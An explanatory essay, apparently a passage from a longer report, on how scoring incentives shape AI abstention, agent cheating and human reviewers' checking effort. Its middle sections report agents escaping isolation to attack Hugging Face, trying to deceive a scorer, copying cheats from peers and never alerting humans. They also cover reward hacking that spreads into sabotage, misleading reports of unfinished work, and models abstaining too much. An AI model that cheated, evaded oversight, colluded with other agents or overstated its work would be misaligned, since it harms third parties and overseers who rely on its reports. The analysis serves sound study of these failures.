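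Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that stating a penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect. They gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and always answers averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question. The type of question may explain some of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' results. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model may have no basis for an answer, but it can usually work through a mathematics problem to some answer.

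A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following a stated confidence threshold, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should increase abstention, barely changed it with the line in place (−0.8 percentage points) and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line. In the worst case, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence.

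*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. Under the scoring described in the prompt, a right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost between 0.5 and 2, and abstaining scored 0, so choosing any option lost points. According to Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did. The wording of a prompt seems to matter more than the incentive it describes. Similarly, promised tips had no reliable effect on accuracy in experiments by Meincke and colleagues.

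### When a model misjudges its own confidence

A stated penalty can't help a model that misjudges its own chances of being right. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions that it treats as 90% certain. Under a threshold of 0.75, it will answer all of them and lose an average of 0.6 points on each, even though it applies the rule perfectly. Kalai and colleagues reply that an open rubric at least exposes this overconfidence through a negative score, which gives a developer who wants a better score a reason to fix it.

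Moon found that misjudged confidence was only part of the problem. In one test, the prompt gave the model a candidate answer and the exact probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Better self-knowledge alone would therefore not have made them follow the rule. These were small models, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold, so the failure may shrink as models become more capable.

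In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also looked inside ten models as they responded to a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its strongest leaning towards a word that begins an answer with its strongest leaning towards a word that begins an abstention. Given one question of each kind, the models leaned further towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time, so they could partly distinguish the two. But they still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

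Nguyen and colleagues traced this guessing to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers make the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers counteract this, often too weakly. A small classifier that read the activity of these components was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning was. The models therefore contained useful information that their default behaviour did not fully use. However, the experiment mostly concerns recognising that a passage lacks the answer, which is a different skill from recognising that one's memory of a birthday is unreliable.

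Asking a model how sure it is may not recover that information. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence in one of ten bands, and then decide whether to stand by the answer or abstain. The ratings were better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

### Taking the decision away from the model

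Developers can instead apply the threshold themselves. They estimate the probability that each answer is correct, release the answer if the estimate is above t, and otherwise show "I don't know". Raising the threshold then never produces more answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) used a cautious version of this rule, taking the lowest of a range of probability estimates. When the penalty for an error was half the reward for a right answer, a Llama model answered 54% of a set of conversational questions, with 93% accuracy. When the penalty was four times the reward, it answered 16% and got all of them right.

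The quality of the estimate then matters most. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compared two ways to filter the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. One used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, adjusted to match observed accuracy, and the other used a selector trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Both were tested on a set of trivia questions, with results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Using its own judgement, the model answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. Because the model answered more questions at a lower error rate, the selector was better at telling good answers from bad, not just more cautious.

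Neither filter transferred well to a new dataset. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, the selector's average score stayed slightly below zero, the score a model gets by always abstaining. Moon found that an external threshold lost its advantage at t = 0.75 when calibrated on one dataset and used on another. An office that buys such a filter would need to calibrate it on its own questions, which requires knowing the right answers to many of them.

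### Putting the penalty into training

Unlike a penalty described in the prompt, a penalty applied in training changes the model. In an earlier experiment, Terven and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B with either right-or-wrong rewards or rewards that penalised errors, and scored both with a penalty for errors. The model trained with penalties scored 0.17 points per question higher on the trivia set and 0.31 higher on NQ-Open. This is more direct evidence for the incentive account than the survey of benchmarks, because the researchers deliberately varied the reward. However, the penalised model's scores were close to zero, so training had mainly stopped it from making guesses that would lose points.

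Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Without a penalty, it got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles but 60–95% of hard ones. At a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%, which suggests that the model had not lost the ability to solve them. Training a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated worked less well, with the model responding only weakly to the stated penalty.

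Training models to abstain may be hard partly because of how the training algorithm works. The algorithm samples several responses to the same question and strengthens those that score above the others. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If every sampled response attempts an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards equally, and the comparison between them doesn't change. Even if abstaining would earn a much higher reward, the model can't learn this from the comparison unless it sometimes abstains during training. Their attempts to improve this training were inconclusive.

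### Too much abstention

A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. The puzzle model of Mohamadi and colleagues ended up abstaining on every question when the penalty was 20. Models can also be too cautious when the stated penalty is tiny. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions under a threshold of only 10%.

Less extreme cases are harder to judge. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers also fell, from 88.6% to about 63%. The model lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not for a student who can check the answer at the back of the book.

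Open rubrics offer some protection against models that abstain more often regardless of the threshold. They can include a threshold of zero, where every abstention gives up a chance of a point, so such a model will lose at zero what it gains at 0.9. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

Outside a benchmark, hardly anyone states a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A claimant who asks the benefits office's chatbot for her appeal deadline doesn't add that a wrong date would make her lose the appeal, while "I don't know" would only mean she has to make a phone call. The model has to work out the stakes from the question. It can also give answers that don't fit a scale of right, wrong and abstain, such as telling her that the deadline is probably a month away and that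 the exact date is on her decision letter.

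## What do models do when cheating pays and stopping does not?

A model answering a question can guess or abstain. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, can also make an unfinished task look finished. If a convincing fake scores as well as real work and admitting failure scores nothing, the scoring favours faking, much as scoring on accuracy alone favours guessing. Incentives of this kind contributed to an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026.

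### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data.

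Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three are staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the other is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They report that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

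Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. The benchmark's creators had not planned this, but they estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI instead counts the tasks that none of its models had ever solved before the incident. There were 198 of these, or 22% of all tasks, though some may only be very hard. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

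Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned full marks. But their instructions said that any approach other than the intended one would fail, and some agents had read the benchmark's published paper. They concluded that the scorer would check both whether the flag was correct and whether the transcript showed that they had obtained it through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist, and attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

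### The payoffs for solving, cheating and reporting

The table gives the score for each action, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Action | Solvable task | Impossible task, actual scorer | Impossible task, scorer the agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve it as intended | 1 | Not available | Not available |
| Submit a flag obtained by cheating | 1 | 1 | 1 if the transcript hides the cheating, otherwise 0 |
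| Report the task as impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is an inference. The scorer checked for the correct flag, which an honest report of failure presumably wouldn't contain. OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks without a "safe exit".

If a cheat passes with probability q, cheating scores q on average and reporting scores 0, so cheating scores higher whenever q is above zero, however strict the scorer. The agents expected a stricter scorer than the real one, which made their behaviour worse. If they had known that the flag was enough, they could have cheated quietly and stopped. Instead, they expected a second check and had no other way to score, so they looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts and for information about how the scorer worked.

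The table doesn't include the harm to Hugging Face. A human contractor with an impossible assignment might also be tempted to fake the result, but they would risk dismissal and prosecution by breaking into another company, and they would have to spend several days on the work. The agents had a compute budget, and using it up didn't lower their score, so continuing had almost no downside for them despite the serious harm to others.

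However, this was an evaluation, so the scores did not change the models' parameters, and no agent gained anything by passing. The payoffs can explain the behaviour only if earlier training had left the models disposed to pursue a passing score. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes training that could have done this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another had to give a post a particular timestamp through an interface that offered no way to set one. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating and probing of this sort had become more common as training went on.

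### Persistence and peers

Models can also keep going because training has made them persistent in general. Developers want agents that don't give up on hard problems, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Participation in the message board could rise with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning an agent did. That fits persistence, but an agent that works longer also has more time to come across the message board.

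The agents' stated reasons suggest that many were also thinking about the score. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely. The model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, so its classifications may have been too charitable.

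Some behaviour is hard to explain as an agent trying to raise its own score. Several agents risked breaking their own runs, or ended them early, to learn about the scorer for the others. They did this partly because many believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early. One such agent still had a very large budget but reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose. Others wrote that they wanted to be helpful, or took on work without considering whether it would benefit their own task.

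Peers also weakened the agents' objections. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but over 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took the post as authorisation. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

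Instructions and surrounding software also affect what a model does. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. If this change has that much effect, the lack of a reward for stopping is not enough on its own to produce an attack.

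The agents probably had a reason to look for a way to cheat because the tasks were impossible and only success earned a score. Training had probably made them good at looking and slow to stop, and contact with each other seems to have turned their separate attempts at cheating into a coordinated attack. The incident can't show how much each factor contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without credit for an honest report, and with and without contact between agents.

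### Seeing a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied the contact between agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design, main outcome and analysis of each experiment before it began. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming problems in which one visible test requires a wrong answer. Correct code fails that test, so an agent can pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises the test input and returns the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed agents to write "ABORT" and explain the problem.

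Agents were allowed to stop, but only passing code earned the label "accepted". Agents working alone had payoffs similar to those in the ExploitGym table, yet only 7% of them cheated. The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
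|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance changed no parameters and gave the agents no reward, but they could tell from it what the system would let through. This shows more clearly than the Hugging Face incident that beliefs about scoring affect behaviour, because Vaid changed the information and kept the model the same.

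The results for rejected cheats are harder to explain by incentives. If agents copied cheats only because cheats were accepted, a rejection should have stopped them. Vaid suggests that agents can also learn from a teammate's cheat that every correct solution fails the faulty test, and see code that passes it. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. So acceptance seems to act as permission, while the example makes cheating easier to think of. If an organisation catches a cheat but leaves it in a shared record, other agents can still copy it.

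Timing matters for warnings too. When an honest agent posted a message identifying the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the cheat had already been labelled "accepted".

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents on the message board similarly learned methods from one another without knowing whether any of the methods would pass. When the networks worked on a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

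Not all models responded in the same way. When the models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *ImpossibleBench* found in 2025 that stronger models generally cheated more, but Claude's result is evidence that greater capability need not lead to more cheating. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

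### What rewarded cheating teaches

Vaid's agents had fixed parameters. Rewarding a cheat during training changes the model itself, which may then learn more than that particular trick. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, after using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tests also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

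MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that if the training prompt said exploiting the tests was acceptable, the models still learned to do it, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. This method is called inoculation prompting. The reward for each action was the same with or without the added prompt, so reward alone does not determine what a model learns from cheating. One hypothesis is that a model that cheats against the rules comes to treat itself as a bad model in general, whereas a model with permission to cheat has no reason to.

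A team at the UK AI Security Institute (Golechha, Black and Bloom) repeated the work with openly available models and published the results in March 2026 as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one setup, the prompt described several ways to exploit the tests and told the model not to use them, but the reward depended mostly on passing the tests. Under most training settings, all four models learned to exploit the tests despite the instruction.

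The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, the model played a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. After one training run, a 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on the other three tests. In the setup where the prompt described the exploits, the largest model's misbehaviour hardly increased. Golechha and colleagues think larger models, or a greater variety of exploits, might produce a stronger effect.

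They did not find a clear benefit from inoculation prompting either. In their trial with one small model, the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests occurred with inoculation prompts. But this model showed little misalignment to begin with, so there was little for the prompts to prevent.

Jose and Stastny then found both effects in their own replication on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Learning to cheat raised misalignment, and inoculation prompts brought it down to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. They also tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a misalignment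 scale from 0 to 1, training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them.

Together, these studies make it fairly clear that rewarding exploits teaches models to exploit. They also show that wider misbehaviour can follow, though it is uncertain how often this happens outside Anthropic's own training. Even where inoculation prompting works, the model keeps cheating, so a benefits office that bought it would still get faked work.

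### Rewarding models for stopping

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. OpenAI was also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions.

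Suppose an honest report on an impossible task now earns s points and a detected cheat loses L points. Cheating is better only if q − (1 − q)L > s, which gives

q > (s + L) / (1 + L)

Suppose a cheat that passes earns one point. If an honest report earns nothing and getting caught carries no penalty, any chance of passing makes cheating worthwhile. If an honest report earns half a point, cheating is worthwhile only when its chance of passing is above 50%. If getting caught also loses a point, that chance must be above 75%.

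But the same reward can encourage a model to give up too early. If the grader gives 0.3 points for stopping, whether or not the task is possible, a model with a 25% chance of solving a difficult task scores better by stopping. The grader therefore has to reward only correct reports that a task is impossible. A few failures are weak evidence for such a report. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible and each separate attempt at a solvable task has a 10% chance of success. After five failures, the probability that the task is impossible is only 32%, so a model that reported it as impossible then would usually be wrong. After twenty failures, the probability is 70%.

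A penalty for false reports can correct this. If a correct report earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, the threshold rule makes reporting worthwhile only when the report is more than 75% likely to be correct, which takes at least 23 failures in this example. But the penalty also keeps the agent working on impossible tasks for longer, and the longer OpenAI's agents worked, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings.

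These predictions come from the arithmetic, and a trained model may not follow them exactly. Some related evidence suggests that models can learn to stop too soon. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to end their work prematurely even when they had room to continue.

Grading also requires knowing which tasks are impossible. This is known in *ImpossibleBench* because the researchers planted the faults, but nobody has a complete list for ExploitGym. If OpenAI treated all 198 unsolved tasks as impossible, it would train its models to give up on any that are merely difficult, and the models would then never produce the solutions that could prove the label wrong. This is the selective labels problem again, because when a model stops, nobody sees whether it could have solved the task.

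Asking for more detail can discourage lazy reports. In the escalation channel in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an agent is asked to explain what it tried, why each approach failed and what a human should investigate. A grader can check this explanation against the record of the agent's work, which it couldn't do if the agent wrote only "impossible".

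Rewarding requests for clarification shifts some of the work onto people. Asking a question takes the agent almost no effort, but answering it takes up the time of someone who may have forty files to get through. If the grading doesn't count that time, a model scores well by asking about every small ambiguity, and the person answering has a reason to reply without reading.

An agent that doesn't finish a task may do part of the work and describe it as complete, rather than abandon it. *Quantifying Overclaiming* found that agents often left requested work unfinished and commonly gave misleading accounts of it. The paper points out that a grader may rate a report that admits partial work below one that claims completeness, in which case training would penalise the admission. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI has attributed to graders that rewarded attempts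 that looked successful.

A model penalised only for false statements can avoid the penalty by saying very little. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) proposes scoring the work and the report separately, and testing the scoring on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one so full of caveats that it is little use. All three should receive the same score for the work, and the accurate report should receive the best score for reporting. An automatic detector could supply these scores during training, but if it is imperfect, agents may learn to write reports that it wrongly accepts.

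## When does it pay a reviewer to check?

Checking a file takes a reviewer time and attention whether or not she finds a mistake. As the model improves, she finds fewer mistakes for the same effort, so pay that depends on correct results gives her less reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version of the paradox and proposed a way around it.

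### The effort model

Suppose the model errs with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0, which means accepting whatever the model produced, and 1, which means checking completely. If the output is wrong, she catches and corrects the error with probability q(e). Her effort costs her c(e) in time and strain. The final output is wrong only if the model errs and she misses the error, so its accuracy is

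1 − p(1 − q(e))

The office sees results but not effort. Take the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the office pays R for each correct final output. Her expected gain from a file is then

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate pR and her cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = pR, or e = 1 if pR is greater than 1. The first rate includes p, the probability that the model is wrong, because her effort changes the result only in that case. When the model is right, she earns R for agreeing whether or not she read the file.

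The table shows what it takes to hold her effort at 0.5.

| Model's error rate p | Reward R | Expected pay per file | Errors caught per 1,000 files | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

The reviewer's effort costs her 0.125 per file in every row. In the last row, nearly all her pay is for work the model did.

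If the office keeps R at 5 instead, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and then to 0.005 as the model improves. Final accuracy still rises, from 95% to about 99.9%, because the model's improvement outweighs her reduced effort. But an earlier upgrade makes final decisions worse. With a model that errs on 20% of files, R = 5 is enough for full effort, and she catches every error. If the office upgrades to a model that errs on 10%, her effort halves and 5% of final outputs are wrong.

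According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm facing this paradox may sensibly delay adopting better AI, let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans reached a similar conclusion from a different model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They found that an organisation that wants effort from its staff is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

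### Other ways of paying for accuracy

Yin and colleagues show that the problem does not depend on the simple formulas above. They assume only that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and catches no more errors than the last. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer is risk-neutral (she values a gamble at its average payout), then sustaining any given effort requires

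E[W] ≥ C/p

where W is her pay per task and C depends on the effort wanted. Random spot checks don't help. If the office checks one file in ten, the reward on a checked file has to be ten times as large, and the model was probably right about that file too.

Their second result covers every rule that raises pay with accuracy, including targets for a whole batch and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. With μ for the reviewer's utility from money, the requirement becomes

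E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))

For a risk-neutral reviewer, the right-hand side is C log(1/p). It triples as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while the linear bound grows a hundredfold, but it still grows without limit as p approaches 0. Effort can raise accuracy by at most p, so pay has to rise very steeply as accuracy nears 1. If the slope of the pay curve is at least C/(1 − x) at every accuracy x, pay rises without limit as x approaches 1.

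The model's assumption that pay cannot fall below zero matters a great deal. At p = 0.001, a fine of 500 for each missed error would lead the reviewer to make the same effort as a reward of 500 for each correct output. The fines would average only 0.25 per file, and a wage of 0.375 per file would cover both the fines and the cost of her effort. But at that wage, a reviewer who handles forty files a day would need thirty-three days to earn enough to pay one fine.

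The proof of the general result also requires a single pay rule that sustains effort at every error rate. An office that rewrites the rule as the model improves could, in theory, avoid the logarithm. At p = 0.001, a bonus of about 824 for a batch of 1,000 files with no errors would hold effort at 0.5, with average pay of 0.5 per file. However, the office would have to learn the truth about all 1,000 files, and the reviewer would be paid nothing for about 39% of batches. If she heard early that she had missed an error, she would have no reason to check the rest of the batch.

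### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues' solution is to pay for catching errors that the office has planted. With probability ρ, a file becomes a sentinel task, which shows the reviewer a wrong output whose correct answer the office already knows. She earns a bonus b if she corrects it. Because she chooses her effort before she knows which kind of file she has, her expected gain from the bonus is ρbe − e²/2, and she chooses

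e = ρb

The reviewer's effort and expected bonus no longer depend on the model's error rate. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 10, her effort is 0.5 and her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per file. In a day of forty files, she sees on average two planted errors, catches one and earns 10.

Only the product of ρ and b matters to a risk-neutral reviewer, so planting errors in 1% of files with a bonus of 50 would work equally well. Rarer sentinels waste less of her time, but a risk-averse reviewer values a large, rare bonus at less than its average payout, so she would need a larger bonus.

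Sentinels make it cheaper to get a reviewer to check, but real errors remain just as rare. At p = 0.001 the reviewer catches one real error in every 2,000 files, so the office pays 500 in bonuses per real error caught. That is far below the 999,500 in the earlier table, but if a real error causes less than 500 in harm, the office should accept less checking or none.

### What the planted errors have to be like

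The office can make a sentinel by altering a correct output or by reusing an old file that contains a corrected model error. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk, but they may not resemble the model's natural mistakes. Old files contain natural mistakes in limited supply. For example, a benefits office could use fraud flags that a tribunal later overturned, but it has no such record for people whose benefits were wrongly stopped and who never appealed. Its sentinels would therefore mostly reward the reviewer for finding kinds of error that the office already knows about.

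The scheme fails if the reviewer can recognise a sentinel without checking the file. Yin and colleagues show that her effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. Her effort is 0.5 if she puts that probability at 0.05 and 0.4 if she puts it at 0.04, but it falls to zero if she is certain that the file is ordinary.

If the reviewer can only accept or override, she can also collect every bonus by overriding every file unread, because the model output on a sentinel is always wrong. This earns her 0.5 per file, while a diligent reviewer earns 0.25, or 0.125 after subtracting the cost of effort. The effort model rules this out by assuming that she accepts any output in which she has found no error. A real office would also have to plant correct outputs and penalise her for overriding them.

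Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers. It cost roughly 70–80% less than methods that ignored these incentives, for the same statistical precision. It still beat them when the reviewers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort. But the simulated reviewers responded to the bonus because the researchers programmed them to, so the tests can't show how people would respond.

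### Planted threats at airports

Airport security has used something similar for more than two decades. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that projected images of guns and other threats onto X-rays of real bags. Officials hoped that showing screeners fake threats and recording their responses would make them more diligent.

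In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system was set to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the system immediately showed whether the threat was fictional, and if it was, she inspected the bag again without it. Screeners who caught more projected threats were also better at catching people the airport sent through with real prohibited items. Performance on planted errors can therefore be a fair guide to performance on real ones.

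Judging one person reliably takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for the individual, which takes about 170 images by the standard formula. A benefits reviewer who sees two planted errors a day would need around four months to see that many, though the office can pay her for each catch without ranking her.

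Some projected images look unrealistic, and a screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without searching properly. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

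The airports' experience is weaker evidence for the bonus itself. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require retraining for those who score too low, but projected threats could help even without these consequences. People are worse at finding targets that rarely appear, and planting more targets counteracts that directly. Regular feedback may also make a dull job more engaging.

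### Easy files and hard files

The effort model treats all files alike, but a reviewer can often tell which ones the AI is likely to get wrong. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 files and the office pays 5 per correct output. If the errors could be anywhere, her effort is 0.05 and she will probably catch none of them. If all ten are among fifty files that she can recognise, perhaps claims with foreign income, the error rate in that group is 20%. She then checks those fifty fully, ignores the other 950 and catches all ten errors. The AI is equally accurate in both cases. The Wharton summary recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, as in the second case, over AI that is equally reliable everywhere.

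An office can also sort the cases itself. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost no further benefit.

Even when a reviewer knows a file is hard, checking it isn't always worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. In one example, difficulty h runs from 0 to 1, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7h and the worker with probability 1 − 0.5h. Checking and redoing both take more effort as h rises. The table applies the paper's formulas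 to a worker of medium speed who is not very good at spotting errors (β = 0.5 and α = 0.3 in the paper's notation). She delegates without checking at all three levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty h | AI's error rate | Benefit per unit of checking, at the start | Cost per unit of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.54 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.5 | 35% | 1.68 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.84 | 1.50 | No |

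The reviewer doesn't check the AI's work on the easy task because it makes too few errors there. She also doesn't check the hardest task, where the AI does worst and is usually wrong. Checking that task takes a lot of work, and if she finds an error, redoing the task herself also takes a lot of work and fails half the time.

In this model, a slightly better AI can also lead a fast worker with weak checking skills to switch from doing the whole task herself to delegating it unchecked, which lowers the quality of her work. Huang and colleagues find that paying directly for observable checking makes workers check in more situations. To do this, the office must be able to observe real checking, because a reviewer who earns a bonus for opening documents may open them without reading them.

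Yin and colleagues suggest larger bonuses or more frequent sentinels for harder files. The office would have to offer the larger bonus on all files of that difficulty, since offering it only on the sentinels would reveal which files are sentinels.

### When firms stop asking for care

A firm that finds careful work too expensive can redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, examine this choice. In their model, high effort costs the worker c_H and always gives a good result, while low effort costs c_L and gives a good result with probability r. Pay cannot be negative, so to get high effort the firm must pay at least

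(c_H − c_L)/(1 − r)

for a good result. If low effort means accepting a model's output unread, 1 − r is the model's error rate, and the wage grows as 1/p once more. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same free-riding effect in investment work, where better AI makes success likelier for a worker who shirks.

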